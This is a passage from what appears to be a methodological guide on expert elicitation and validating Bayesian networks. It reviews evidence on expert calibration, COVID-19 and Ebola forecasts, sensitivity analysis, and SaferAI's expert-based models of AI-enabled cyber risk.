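How far a modeller should widen experts' ranges depends on how wrong experts usually are. Analysts can measure this only with questions whose answers later become known. Most of the evidence comes from studies that used Cooke's Classical Model, because they always include calibration questions. Researchers have also scored experts' forecasts made during the COVID-19 and Ebola epidemics.

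### The largest set of scored judgements

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies conducted since 2006. In these, 530 experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for 580 quantities from their own fields, which ranged from ice sheets to food-borne disease. About three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy, indicating poor calibration. Many studies had only ten calibration questions, so some of the quarter who passed were probably overconfident too. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, found that far too many true values fell in the lowest and highest percentiles of the same experts' distributions, as happens when ranges are too narrow.

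Combining the experts' judgements gave better answers. Cooke and colleagues compared the simplest combination, the average of the experts' medians, with the median of the pooled distribution. The error of the averaged medians was typically 1.46 times that of the median of an equal-weight pool, and 1.65 times that of the median of a performance-weighted pool. The researchers call these improvements of 46% and 65%, which correspond to reductions in error of about 32% and 39%.

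Pooling helps because one extreme answer can greatly change an average but hardly changes the median of a pool. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to 200.

Performance weights reduced the typical error much less than pooling did. The equal-weight pool missed by only about 13% more than the performance-weighted one (1.65 against 1.46), and the comparison is biased in favour of the weights because the same questions were used to set and test them. A modeller with no calibration questions can therefore get most of the gain, provided the experts give whole distributions. Even so, the performance-weighted median was within 10% of the truth for only 94 of 569 quantities, or about one in six.

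### Testing the weights on new questions

A fairer test sets the weights with some of the calibration questions and scores the result on the others. Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. A study with ten questions has 45 possible sets of eight. For each set, they computed the weights and scored both kinds of pool on the remaining two questions. They then averaged the scores over all 45 sets.

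Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to all 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42. In the 33 studies, performance weighting typically scored 3.4 times as high as equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on new ones.

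This score multiplies statistical accuracy by information, so a pool can score higher by giving narrower ranges. Performance weighting won mostly this way. On new questions, its average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but its information score was much higher.

With only two test questions, this trade-off can favour overconfidence. If one pool is perfectly calibrated and another's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, their accuracy scores on two questions would average about 0.56 and 0.33. The overconfident pool would still win if its information score were twice as high. Winning the test is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration than it sounds. A modeller who is mainly worried about ranges that are too narrow has reason to prefer equal weights.

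### Objections to the evidence

Weights based on so few calibration questions are unstable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Only eight experts received any weight under any of these choices, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions the analysts left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their test supports the method in general but cannot validate the weights used in a particular study.

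Luck alone does not explain the differences in accuracy between experts. Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference in skill. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that the experts are interchangeable in about a fifth of panels.

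The shuffling cannot show whether the skill carries over to the questions experts were brought in to answer, which was O'Hagan's complaint about earlier comparisons. Analysts rarely learn those answers, because they turn to experts when the answers are hard to get by other means. Choosing better experts may also not solve the main problem. In the ice-sheet study, Nane and Cooke attribute 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within experts' distributions to the question and less than 2% to the expert. On a hard question, most of the panel missed in the same direction, and weighting the experts differently cannot correct an error they all share.

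Cooke invented the method and is an author of all the tests described so far, although the data are public. Other researchers have found weaker evidence for it. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the pool on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40.

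Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert puts a coin's chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often, so the experts deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the pool gives a tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the reverse effect, so the pool always predicts the missing toss badly. They also report that Lin and Cheng's calculations disagree with the standard software. The reply is reasonable, but a test by people with no stake in the method, using a procedure both sides accepted beforehand, would be more convincing.

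Gains were also small in ecology. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues analysed 58 experts' answers to 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The experts worked in eight groups using the IDEA protocol, and monitoring later supplied the true values. Only 23 of the 58 experts scored above 0.05 for statistical accuracy.

The median group scored 0.36 for accuracy with equal weights. No version of performance weighting improved on that, although the best versions gave narrower distributions. With those versions, some groups' best estimates were further from the truth than their own median member's. Averaging the percentiles, IDEA's usual last step, gave a median accuracy score of only 0.10. Hemming and colleagues conclude that nobody can know in advance whether performance weights will help. For a project of a few weeks,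 it is therefore hard to justify writing calibration questions just to get the weights, though analysts may still want them to find out how overconfident the panel is.

### When averages do not settle down

Modellers in a hurry often ask each expert for one number and average the replies. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that this can fail no matter how many experts take part, because the errors have a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the average.

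*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) illustrates the problem with a computer that draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps a running average. The average soon settles near 0.5, because no draw can exceed 1, so the thousandth can move it by at most a thousandth. If each number is replaced by its inverse, so that 0.1 becomes 10 and 0.001 becomes 1,000, the average never settles. The chance that an inverse exceeds x is 1/x, so one value above 1,000 is expected among 1,000 draws, and it alone adds at least 1 to the average. Among a million draws, one value above a million is expected, and it again adds at least 1. The running average tends to grow with the logarithm of the number of draws, from roughly 7 after 1,000 to roughly 14 after a million.

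Experts' percentage errors can behave like this because they are lopsided. Someone who underestimates a positive quantity can be wrong by at most 100%, but there is no limit to an overestimate. Cooke examined 10,189 forecasts from 40 panels and found that the running average of the errors kept jumping as new extremes appeared. The effect on the combined estimates is dramatic:

| Estimate used | Typical error, with averaged medians as 1 | Mean error, as a multiple of the true value |
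|---|---|---|
| Average of experts' medians | 1 | 1,472 |
| Median of equal-weight pool | 0.68 | 3.8 |
| Median of performance-weighted pool | 0.61 | 2.2 |

The typical errors are geometric means, which a few huge misses hardly affect, whereas those misses determine the last column.

Cooke also argues that adding experts makes averaged point forecasts worse, but the evidence for this is weaker. The mean error of the averaged medians was 23,221 times the true value across the 40 panels, which all had at least ten experts, and 1,472 times across the set of 49 that included smaller panels. But if these mean errors do not converge, comparing them proves little, because a single question with a tiny true answer could account for the gap. The correlation between panel size and error was positive but weak.

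Simple averages have worked well in other forecasting research. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review, describes the simple average of point forecasts as surprisingly robust. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports that averaging economists' predictions improves accuracy, with most of the gain coming from the first five to ten forecasters. These findings are compatible with Cooke's if the two concern different kinds of quantity. Economists rarely disagree about next year's inflation by a factor of a thousand, but specialists may disagree that much about the number of viruses in a blood sample.

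Averaging is safer for most entries in a probability table, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and this limits the error in percentage points. It is riskier for rare events. If four experts put a complication at 0.01% and a fifth puts it at 5%, the average is about 1%, a hundred times what most of them believe. Pooling does not solve this if the modeller enters only the pool's mean in the table. The gains that Cooke and colleagues measured came from using the pool's median. When experts differ this much, the modeller should ask them why before combining their estimates, and should run the model with both values.

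### Forecasts in the first months of COVID-19

For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed specialists in modelling infectious disease every week from mid-February to mid-May 2020. Forty-one people took part, about 19 in a typical week. They answered 73 questions, 48 of which later had measurable answers, and the researchers pooled the experts' distributions with equal weights.

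The pool's 90% range for the number of confirmed US cases at the end of each week contained the true figure all 13 times. McAndrew and Reich suspect that the ranges were too wide. They may be right, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also get 13 out of 13 about a quarter of the time. The pool's median was on average 51% below the reported number of cases in the first four surveys, but the average difference in the other nine was 2.5%. The growing supply of data may have helped, as may the feedback on earlier forecasts that the experts began receiving in March.

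The pool anticipated the scale of the disaster better than its median suggests. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, it gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The reported total was 336,802. In late March, a computer model used by the federal government predicted 81,000. In all five surveys, the pool's median was too low, but its range included the final number. Because the five forecasts were of the same outcome, they are weaker evidence of accuracy than five separate successes would be.

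The experts' pooled judgement beat at least half of the individual experts on 36 of 44 questions. Weighting the experts by their past performance did not significantly improve the pooled judgement, because those who did well one week often did badly the next.

The experts did worst when estimating the share of all infections that had been confirmed by a test, which nobody could observe. Their medians were between 6% and 16%, close to what computer models suggested at the time. Most models fitted a year later implied far more hidden infections in early March, and the share detected may have been as low as 0.1%. The experts had probably relied on the early models and shared their errors. This matters for disease models, where many variables are also hidden.

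Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, put four questions to 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020, asking them individually instead of pooling a panel. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. Everyone gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

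| Question, as of the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges containing the outcome | Public's ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

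The experts did much better than the public on all four questions but were still overconfident on each. Members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test did somewhat better than the rest, but their ranges contained the outcome at most 27% of the time. Only the number of deaths was a direct count. For the other three outcomes, Recchia and colleagues relied on fatality rates that a team at Imperial College London had estimated in October 2020, so some of the apparent error may come from errors in those estimates.

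The American pool was probably better calibrated than the British individuals because disagreement among its members widened its ranges and because most of its successes were forecasts for the same week. The British experts had to forecast more than eight months ahead, through several policy changes. A modeller who consults one specialist should expect accuracy closer to the British figures.

### Experts against models in an Ebola outbreak

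*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) compared expert forecasts with those of mathematical models as an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was ending. Between November 2019 and March 2020, the researchers held 40 interviews with 15 experts, most of whom worked for the World Health Organization or the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Using the roulette method, the experts placed 20 counters, each worth 5% probability, to show how many cases they expected in each health zone in the next month. The researchers converted these forecasts into probabilities of at least 2, 6, 10 or 20 cases, and did the same for two models, which predicted cases from recent numbers in the same zone and in other zones.

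They scored each probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. In December, for example, the experts gave Mabalako an average 82% chance of at least two cases, and it had 38, so that average would score 0.18², or 0.03. They gave Mandima 72%, and it had none, which would score 0.52.

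Overall, the experts' averaged forecasts did about as well as the models. No expert was consistently better than the others, which supports asking several. The models were better at the lowest threshold and somewhat better at ranking zones by risk, which a team with limited vaccine needs to do. The experts did better on the zones they could add to the list themselves, where local knowledge should matter most. Even so, only two of the ten experts interviewed that month had named the two zones outside the standard list that went on to have at least two cases.

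Twelve of the 15 experts overestimated the chance that a zone would have at least two cases and underestimated the chance that it would have 20 or more. In January, they gave Beni a 0% chance of reaching 20 cases, but it had 22.

The comparison is not quite fair to the experts, because some gave their forecasts up to two weeks before the month began, while the models used data up to its first day. There were also few cases left to predict, which favours forecasters who expect little to happen. Munday and colleagues did not report how often the experts' ranges contained the true value, because they scored only the probabilities of crossing each threshold.

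### Conditional probabilities, causal effects and whole models

Nearly all of these scores are for single quantities, such as a count or a rate, rather than entries in a probability table. The only example close to a table entry in the epidemic studies is deaths per 1,000 infected, which is the probability of death given infection, an entry with one parent. The British experts' median for their own country was 9.5 and the outcome was 11.8, so their estimate was good enough for many purposes. A disease model would also need this probability for, say, an elderly diabetic with a blood clot. The Dutch cancer network is a better test of such entries because its modellers checked many of them against patient records, but it involved only two experts on a disease they knew well.

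Causal effects are harder still to score. McAndrew and Reich asked experts for two forecasts of daily cases in Texas five weeks later, one if the state kept loosening its restrictions and one if it did not. The medians of the pooled forecasts were 1,358 and 825, so the experts thought that loosening would raise cases by about 65%. Texas kept loosening, and the actual number was nearly 1,800. Because nobody could observe how many cases Texas would have had otherwise, this result fits the experts' view that loosening would raise cases, but it would also fit a panel that had underestimated the epidemic and was wrong about the restrictions.

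The same questions for Georgia and Washington have another difficulty, because neither state followed either scenario exactly. Georgia extended its stay-at-home order only for people at high risk, which the researchers counted as not loosening.

Randomised trials would give a cleaner test. Before a drug trial reports, analysts could ask specialists to estimate the chance of recovery with and without the drug, then score both estimates and the difference between them against the results. During an epidemic, several trials may report within months, so a modelling team could draw calibration questions from them that resemble the causal strengths in its probability tables.

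None of these studies scored a whole network. Even if every entry is accurate, the network's diagram can still be wrong, as it was in the invented town, where both swabs missed the virus for the same reason.

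## How is a finished model checked, and what does expert approval show?

Every table in a network can look reasonable while the answers calculated from the tables together are wrong. Modellers therefore do a sense-check, showing some of those answers to the experts and asking whether they look right. Validation tests the model against its purpose, using evidence that did not go into building it. *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling* (Barons, Hanea and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes validation from verification, which confirms that the software contains the arrows and probabilities the modellers intended. It notes that people use these words inconsistently, so a team that claims to have validated its model may mean only that the experts approved of it.

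### What approval shows

Pitchforth and Mengersen worked with customs officials to build a Bayesian network of how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports. In *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (2013), they describe expert approval as "necessary, but not sufficient" and warn that people who supplied a model's content seldom disagree with their own judgement when asked to review the model.

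Suppose the specialists in the invented town overestimate the swab test's specificity, so the model gives a 94% chance of infection after a positive result instead of 61%. They believe the test is good and expect a positive result to be nearly conclusive, so they approve the model. Their approval shows that the model accurately reflects their mistaken belief.

A modeller usually learns more from an expert's objection than from approval. Experts supply table entries one at a time and rarely work out what follows from them, so the model's answer can surprise them and reveal a mistake. But the experts' intuition may be wrong instead. Eddy's doctors, who thought a positive X-ray meant a 75% chance of cancer, would have objected to a model that correctly gave 8%. The modeller should therefore trace an objection to a particular arrow or entry before changing anything.

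### Trying out the diagram with rough numbers

Modellers can start sense-checking a model before they elicit careful probabilities. They enter rough numbers, chosen only to make the model behave as the experts expect, and look at how its answers change. Mascaro, Woodberry and colleagues (2024) named this step "qualitative parameterisation" in *The practice of qualitative parameterisation in the development of Bayesian networks*. They have built over 100 networks and say that the practice is very common, though modellers seldom report it.

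Their example is a six-variable model of COVID-19. The modellers put the chance of the virus entering a person's nose and throat at about 1% over some period, such as a week. In the model, a severe immune response or a severe lack of oxygen leads to organ failure about 30% of the time, and organ failure leads to death 80% of the time.

The modellers then enter evidence and see how the other variables change. If they enter a death, the chance that the virus had entered the body rises from 1% to about 22%. If they enter survival, it stays at about 1%, because most people survive with or without the virus. The experts judge whether each change has the right direction and roughly the right size. The rise to 22% implies that death is about 28 times as likely with the virus as without it. The experts can also judge this ratio, which none of them supplied.

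If an answer moves the wrong way or too far, the modeller first looks for a faulty table entry. Sometimes no entry could fix the problem because an arrow is missing. In the example, the immune response affects death only through organ failure, so once the modeller rules out organ failure, changing the immune response from none to severe leaves the risk of death the same, whatever numbers the tables contain. If doctors think a severe response can kill in some other way, the modeller needs to add an arrow. Filling in a table can also reveal an unnecessary arrow. If nobody can say how the virus affects a patient's oxygen once the immune response is known, the modeller can remove the direct arrow from the virus to oxygen.

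Entering observations will not expose every wrong arrow. Suppose 20% of patients are severely ill, and 90% of them get oxygen, compared with 10% of the others. Among severely ill patients, 30% die with oxygen and 50% without it. Among the others, 2% die with or without it. A modeller notices that patients on oxygen die more often and draws an arrow from oxygen to death but none from severity to death.

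| Question | Arrow from oxygen only | Arrows from oxygen and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death for a patient seen to be on oxygen | 21% | 21% |
| Risk of death for a patient seen not to be | 3% | 3% |
| Risk if the hospital gives everybody oxygen | 21% | 8% |
| Risk if the hospital gives nobody oxygen | 3% | 12% |

Both diagrams give the same observed risks, so the hospital's death figures for patients with and without oxygen would fit either one. But any doctor would reject a model in which withholding oxygen saves lives. A sense-check of a causal model should therefore include questions about interventions.

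Rough numbers can also stay in a model after they have served their purpose. Mascaro and colleagues advise caution in using them as a starting point for learning from data, because the modellers were confident about the directions of the effects but not the numbers.

### Seven kinds of validity

Pitchforth and Mengersen took their framework from psychometrics, which has long tested measurements of things that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence. They apply each kind of validity separately to the diagram, the states of the variables and the probabilities, so that poor probabilities are not missed because the diagram is good.

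| Validity | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the model fit into what is known about the subject? | Map the neighbouring research and explain any conflict with it |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Show it to experts who did not help to build it |
| Content | Does it contain everything relevant and nothing else? | Compare its variables, arrows and states with the literature |
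| Concurrent | Do its parts behave like the same parts of related networks? | Compare the swab-test part of two disease models |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Compare it with a model of another lung infection |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of other systems? | Ask experts to pick the real model out of several altered versions |
| Predictive | Does it behave like the real system? | Set a variable to an extreme value, or compare forecasts with outcomes |

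Some of these tests are quick. A variable with the states "above twelve people" and "below twelve people" fails on content because it has no state for exactly twelve. In the airport model, setting the number of passengers to zero should make it certain that no passengers are processed. Similarly, setting the virus to absent in a disease model should lower the risk of organ failure to what other causes would produce.

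Some of these tests give stronger evidence than others. Resemblance to an older model supports a new one only if the older model was right and the two systems are alike. The Australian specialists rejected most of a template based on earlier infections, though a diagram that kept it would have done better on convergent validity. When there are no data, Pitchforth and Mengersen also allow a predictive test to use a hypothetical model drawn up by experts, but those experts may make the same mistakes as the ones who built the network. Pitchforth and Mengersen treat validity as evidence that accumulates over many tests, and they offer their framework as a starting point. When they published it, they had not reported applying all of it to a network.

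### Outside reviewers, rival models and later data

The simplest improvement on asking the experts who built the model to check it is to reserve some experts for the checking. A team with eight specialists could hold back two. Where there are too few experts for that, Pitchforth and Mengersen suggest using different experts for different parts of the network, or asking experts to criticise their own answers as a rival would. Reviewers are less likely to anchor on the model's answers if they write down their own first, which the Australian group's newcomers did not do.

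A scenario walkthrough works well when the modeller describes a patient and the reviewers estimate the risk of each outcome before the modeller runs the network. The cases should include some with conflicting evidence, such as a negative swab in a patient with typical symptoms. Reviewers should compare probabilities as well as rankings, since the two methods that Perkusich and colleagues tested both ranked the chosen options first but gave very different probabilities. Old cases with known outcomes make a better test than invented ones, if neither the builders nor the reviewers have used them before.

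Comparing the network with a rival model shows whether its detail is worth having. The rival could be a naive Bayes model or one that uses only the overall frequency of the outcome. The team can also run a second expert-built diagram to see whether it leads to different decisions. Pitchforth and Mengersen cite a study of construction delays that used case studies to draw up alternative networks for comparison.

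The strongest test is to compare forecasts with what happens afterwards, but it needs enough cases. Suppose a model gives each of 20 patients a 30% risk of death, and nine (45%) die. If the model were right, nine or more deaths would still occur about 11% of the time. With 90 deaths among 200 patients, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. The comparison becomes harder if doctors act on the forecasts, because extra care may save a patient whom the model put at high risk. The team should then record who received that care, or test the forecasts for a while before showing them to doctors.

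### Which numbers matter most?

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much its conclusions change. Suppose an infection causes organ failure only through a chain of five steps, and experts give each step an 80% chance of following from the one before. The chance of the whole chain is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. If each step has a 90% chance, the result nearly doubles to 0.59, although few experts could reliably tell 80% from 90%.

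The usual method changes one number at a time. Raising a single step to 90% moves the answer only from 0.33 to 0.37, so a modeller who tried each step separately would conclude that none mattered much. Rohmer describes this limitation of one-at-a-time analysis and notes that varying several entries together by the same method soon becomes unmanageable.

*Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) describes a method for varying many entries at once. It selects the most influential entries and gives each a beta distribution around its original value. The method assumes that the errors in these entries are independent, which is doubtful when the same experts supplied all of them. In the chain, if each step has a typical error of 5 points, the answer has a typical error of about 5 points when the errors are independent, and about 10 when the experts are too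 high or too low on every step together.

In the infection-and-test example, which input affects the answer most depends on the question. The table shows how the chance of infection changes when one input varies and the others stay at their original values.

| Input varied | Range tried | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 61% | 3.4% |
| Share of people infected (the prior) | 5% to 15% | 42% to 71% | 1.6% to 5.3% |
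| Sensitivity | 60% to 80% | 57% to 64% | 4.5% to 2.3% |
| Specificity | 90% to 98% | 44% to 80% | 3.6% to 3.3% |

Suppose that people with a negative test may return to work if their risk is below 5%. Only the prior can raise the risk above that limit, so the modeller should next ask how common infection is among people who come for a swab, or run a small survey. Refining the estimate of specificity is less urgent, even though specificity has the largest effect after a positive test. If the decision is whether to isolate people whose risk is above 50%, both the prior and specificity could change it. The laboratory may be able to measure specificity on samples known to be free of the virus.

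The plausible range of each input matters as much as the formula. Near the original values, one extra percentage point of specificity raises the chance of infection after a positive test by almost five points, while one extra point on the prior raises it by less than three. But if the laboratory knows specificity to within half a point and guesses about the prior differ by ten, the experts should spend their time on the prior. The ranges should come from the spread of the experts' answers, widened to allow for overconfidence. The modeller repeats the analysis after each new answer because the inputs' order of importance may change.

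*Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (2021) describes software tools for finding which changes to a network's probability tables would produce a given result. In the swab example, the chance of infection after a positive test falls below 50% if specificity is under about 92%, the prior is under 7%, or sensitivity is under 45%. An expert may find it easier to say whether specificity could be as low as 92% than to give an exact figure.

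Rohmer uses a small network about brain tumours to show that some errors can matter much more than others. One calculation gives the chance of a tumour in a patient who has raised calcium but is not in a coma. The result depends on how often patients with raised calcium and no tumour fall into a coma. This figure is 80% in the network, which gives about a 13% chance of a tumour. At 90% the chance would be about 23%, and at 95% about 38%. By contrast, two other entries can each take any value from 0% to 100% without moving the overall chance of a coma by more than about 15 points, so eliciting them again would be of little use.

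Most methods need every table to be complete. Leonelli, Smith and Wright (2024), in *The diameter of a stochastic matrix*, propose one that can work with partly filled tables. The diameter of a table is the largest total variation distance between two of its rows. It is 0 if the parents make no difference and 1 if they can completely determine some feature of the child. In a well-known example network about lung disease, the diameter is 0.04 for the table linking a visit to Asia to tuberculosis and 0.80 for the breathlessness table.

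The influence of one variable on another along a chain is at most the product of the diameters of the tables between them, so it cannot grow as it passes down the chain. A visit to Asia therefore changes the chance of an abnormal X-ray by at most 0.04 × 1 × 0.93, or less than 4 percentage points. A modeller could first ask the expert for the two rows of each table that should differ most, and leave tables with small diameters at rough values.

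This shortcut is risky when the model reasons from effects back to causes. Raising the swab's specificity from 95% to 99.5% lowers the share of positive tests by only 4 points but raises the chance of infection after a positive test by 33 points. Sensitivity analysis also assumes the diagram is correct, so it cannot reveal a missing variable.

### A network tested in the field

*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert-built network that helps robots assess injured people after a disaster. The network went through a much harder test than expert approval. Drones and four-legged ground robots examine each casualty from a distance, and separate AI programs estimate signs such as severe bleeding or closed eyes. The network combines these estimates and fills in the signs the programs missed.

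There were no suitable data, so the engineers interviewed three specialists, each with more than ten years' experience in emergency medicine. The engineers then drafted the diagram and turned the specialists' statements into probabilities. They gave a strong link, such as "a lower extremity amputation almost always causes severe hemorrhage", a probability of 80% to 95%, a moderate link 40% to 60%, and a weak link a value close to the baseline. They used these bands only as a guide, and gave a casualty with a head wound a 70% chance of having closed eyes, which falls between the moderate and strong bands. The specialists reviewed the draft for gaps and challenged its assumptions, and the engineers adjusted the tables by hand.

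The team took the system to a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Volunteers and mannequins played casualties, and observers who knew their injuries awarded the points. The results cover two scenarios, with 11 and 9 casualties and nine signs to assess for each person:

| | Robots alone | Robots with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the first scenario (maximum 132) | 25 | 61 |
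| Points in the second scenario (maximum 108) | 16 | 45 |
| Signs assessed, out of 180 | 55 | 171 |
| Correct assessments | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong assessments | 30 | 75 |

The team came fourth out of 11, despite a hardware failure that led it to leave a third scenario out of the analysis. The network clearly helped, but mostly by giving an answer where the robots had given none. The rules awarded no points for either a wrong assessment or a missing one, so a guess could never lower the score. But for a medic, a wrong report that a casualty is not bleeding could be worse than no report.

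In *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026), the same team reports that the network beat random guessing, a weak baseline, on all nine signs. The robots alone gave no assessments of head injuries. The network got 15 of 19 right, but it might have done so by naming the most common state every time. On severe bleeding it got 12 of 19 right, and coin flips would do at least that well about 18% of the time. The scores also covered only the state the system reported, so they do not show whether its probabilities were well calibrated.

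Even with these limits, the test measured how often the model was wrong, which the specialists' review could not do. The model they had reviewed and helped to correct got 44% of its assessments wrong. Some of those errors came from the sensors rather than the tables, which is another reason to test the whole system. Rusiecki and colleagues are using the field data to refine the tables, so they will need data from new casualties to validate the next version.

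### What to write down

People outside the team can repeat these checks only if the model is well documented. Barons and colleagues therefore drew up a checklist for published networks, covering general information, the diagram, the probabilities and the evaluation. Modellers state the model's purpose, define every variable and its states, and say whether the arrows are causal. They also list their sources and say how many experts they questioned, in what fields and by what method. For the evaluation, they describe the validation and sensitivity analysis, and say whether the reviewing experts also helped build the model. The checklist takes about 20 minutes to complete.

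Barons and colleagues tried the checklist on 15 published papers. All 15 gave a purpose, but only about half described it well. About half made clear whether the arrows were causal, which a reader needs to know before trusting the model's predictions about interventions. Of the papers to which each item applied, 79% described a sensitivity analysis and 57% described validation or verification. Only one of six explained how experts had evaluated the model. The percentages are only a rough guide because the sample was small and the checklist was partly based on five of the same papers.

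A hurried team may not manage the full form, but it can keep four things for each influential number: its source, its date, any dissent and the model's version. The checklist has no separate item for dissent or version. *A framework to present Bayesian networks to domain experts and potential users* offers one way to handle disagreement, which is to record the knowledge that conflicts with the model alongside the knowledge that supports it, and to list relevant factors that the modellers left out. For the swab's specificity, an entry might look like this:

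| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Source | Two laboratory specialists, asked separately; no published study of this swab |
| Date | Asked on 3 April; both had read papers published up to 30 March |
| Dissent | One said 95% and the other 99%, because they disagreed about how often samples get contaminated |
| Version | 95% used from version 4; versions 1 to 3 used 99% |

The dissent is worth recording because the two figures give a 61% and an 89% chance of infection after a positive test. A reader who sees only the average cannot know that the specialists' views could lead to different decisions. The dates let someone reading in August spot an entry based on papers from March. The version number links each forecast to the tables that produced it, so the team can score the forecast once the outcome is known.

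## Can language models stand in for experts?

Every method of filling in a network's probabilities takes experts' time, and large networks need more of it than most projects can get. Language models can answer hundreds of questions in minutes, so researchers have started asking them for probabilities they would otherwise get from experts. Much of this work concerns the risk of criminals using AI for cyberattacks, a subject with few experts and thousands of numbers to estimate.

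### Fifty estimates from each expert

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published two papers on modelling AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) uses it to build nine models. Each model is a Bayesian network for one kind of attack on one kind of victim. It estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of groups that attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does.

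In a hypothetical case, 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The annual damage is 10 × 200 × 0.01 × $500,000, or $10 million. If AI raised all four factors by 50%, the damage would rise about fivefold, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. Errors in the experts' estimates multiply in the same way.

The probability of success is also a product, because an attacker has to complete several steps. The experts estimate the chance of completing each step given success in the one before.

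The modellers first estimate every factor for a world without AI, using incident reports and published statistics, and a specialist reviews the figures. In one trial, they falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to the specialist, who objected to all three. The trial involved only one reviewer, but any modeller could use the same method to check whether an expert who approves a table has read it.

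The experts then judge how much AI changes each factor. Nobody has measured this directly, so the modellers tie the question to benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. Cybench has 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The modellers pick five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark. For each task, the experts estimate the factor for criminals who have an AI system that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The benchmark result is thus a parent of every factor in the network that the experts estimate. When a company releases a new AI system, the modellers can use its benchmark result to estimate the risk without reconvening the panel.

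The model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten factors, so each expert must make 50 estimates. The IDEA protocol requires four numbers per estimate, so each expert gives 200 numbers with written reasons, then goes through them all again after the experts' discussion. The process takes weeks or months, even though the modellers skip any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time without AI. They approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Of the nine models, only this one had a human panel.

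Splitting the estimate into so many factors may not make it more accurate. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the team's summary of the project, a critic argued that specialists would do better if someone described the AI system to them and asked for the total yearly damage. Attackers multiply when attacks become profitable, and defenders spend more when losses mount. A specialist can allow for these responses, which are left out when separately estimated factors are multiplied together. The modellers conceded that they treat the factors as independent, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. They had not compared the two approaches, for lack of time and money. Asking the same panel for the total as well would add only one question per level of AI capability, and a large gap between the two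 answers would suggest that the model leaves something out.

### Five experts and two answers

SaferAI had tried the idea on a single factor in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It asked experts to estimate the probability that a criminal group succeeds in creating malicious software once it has completed the earlier steps. Professional forecasters had put this at 25% without AI. The experts met online for two hours and spent 15 minutes on each of five Cybench tasks, which the fastest human teams had solved in 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

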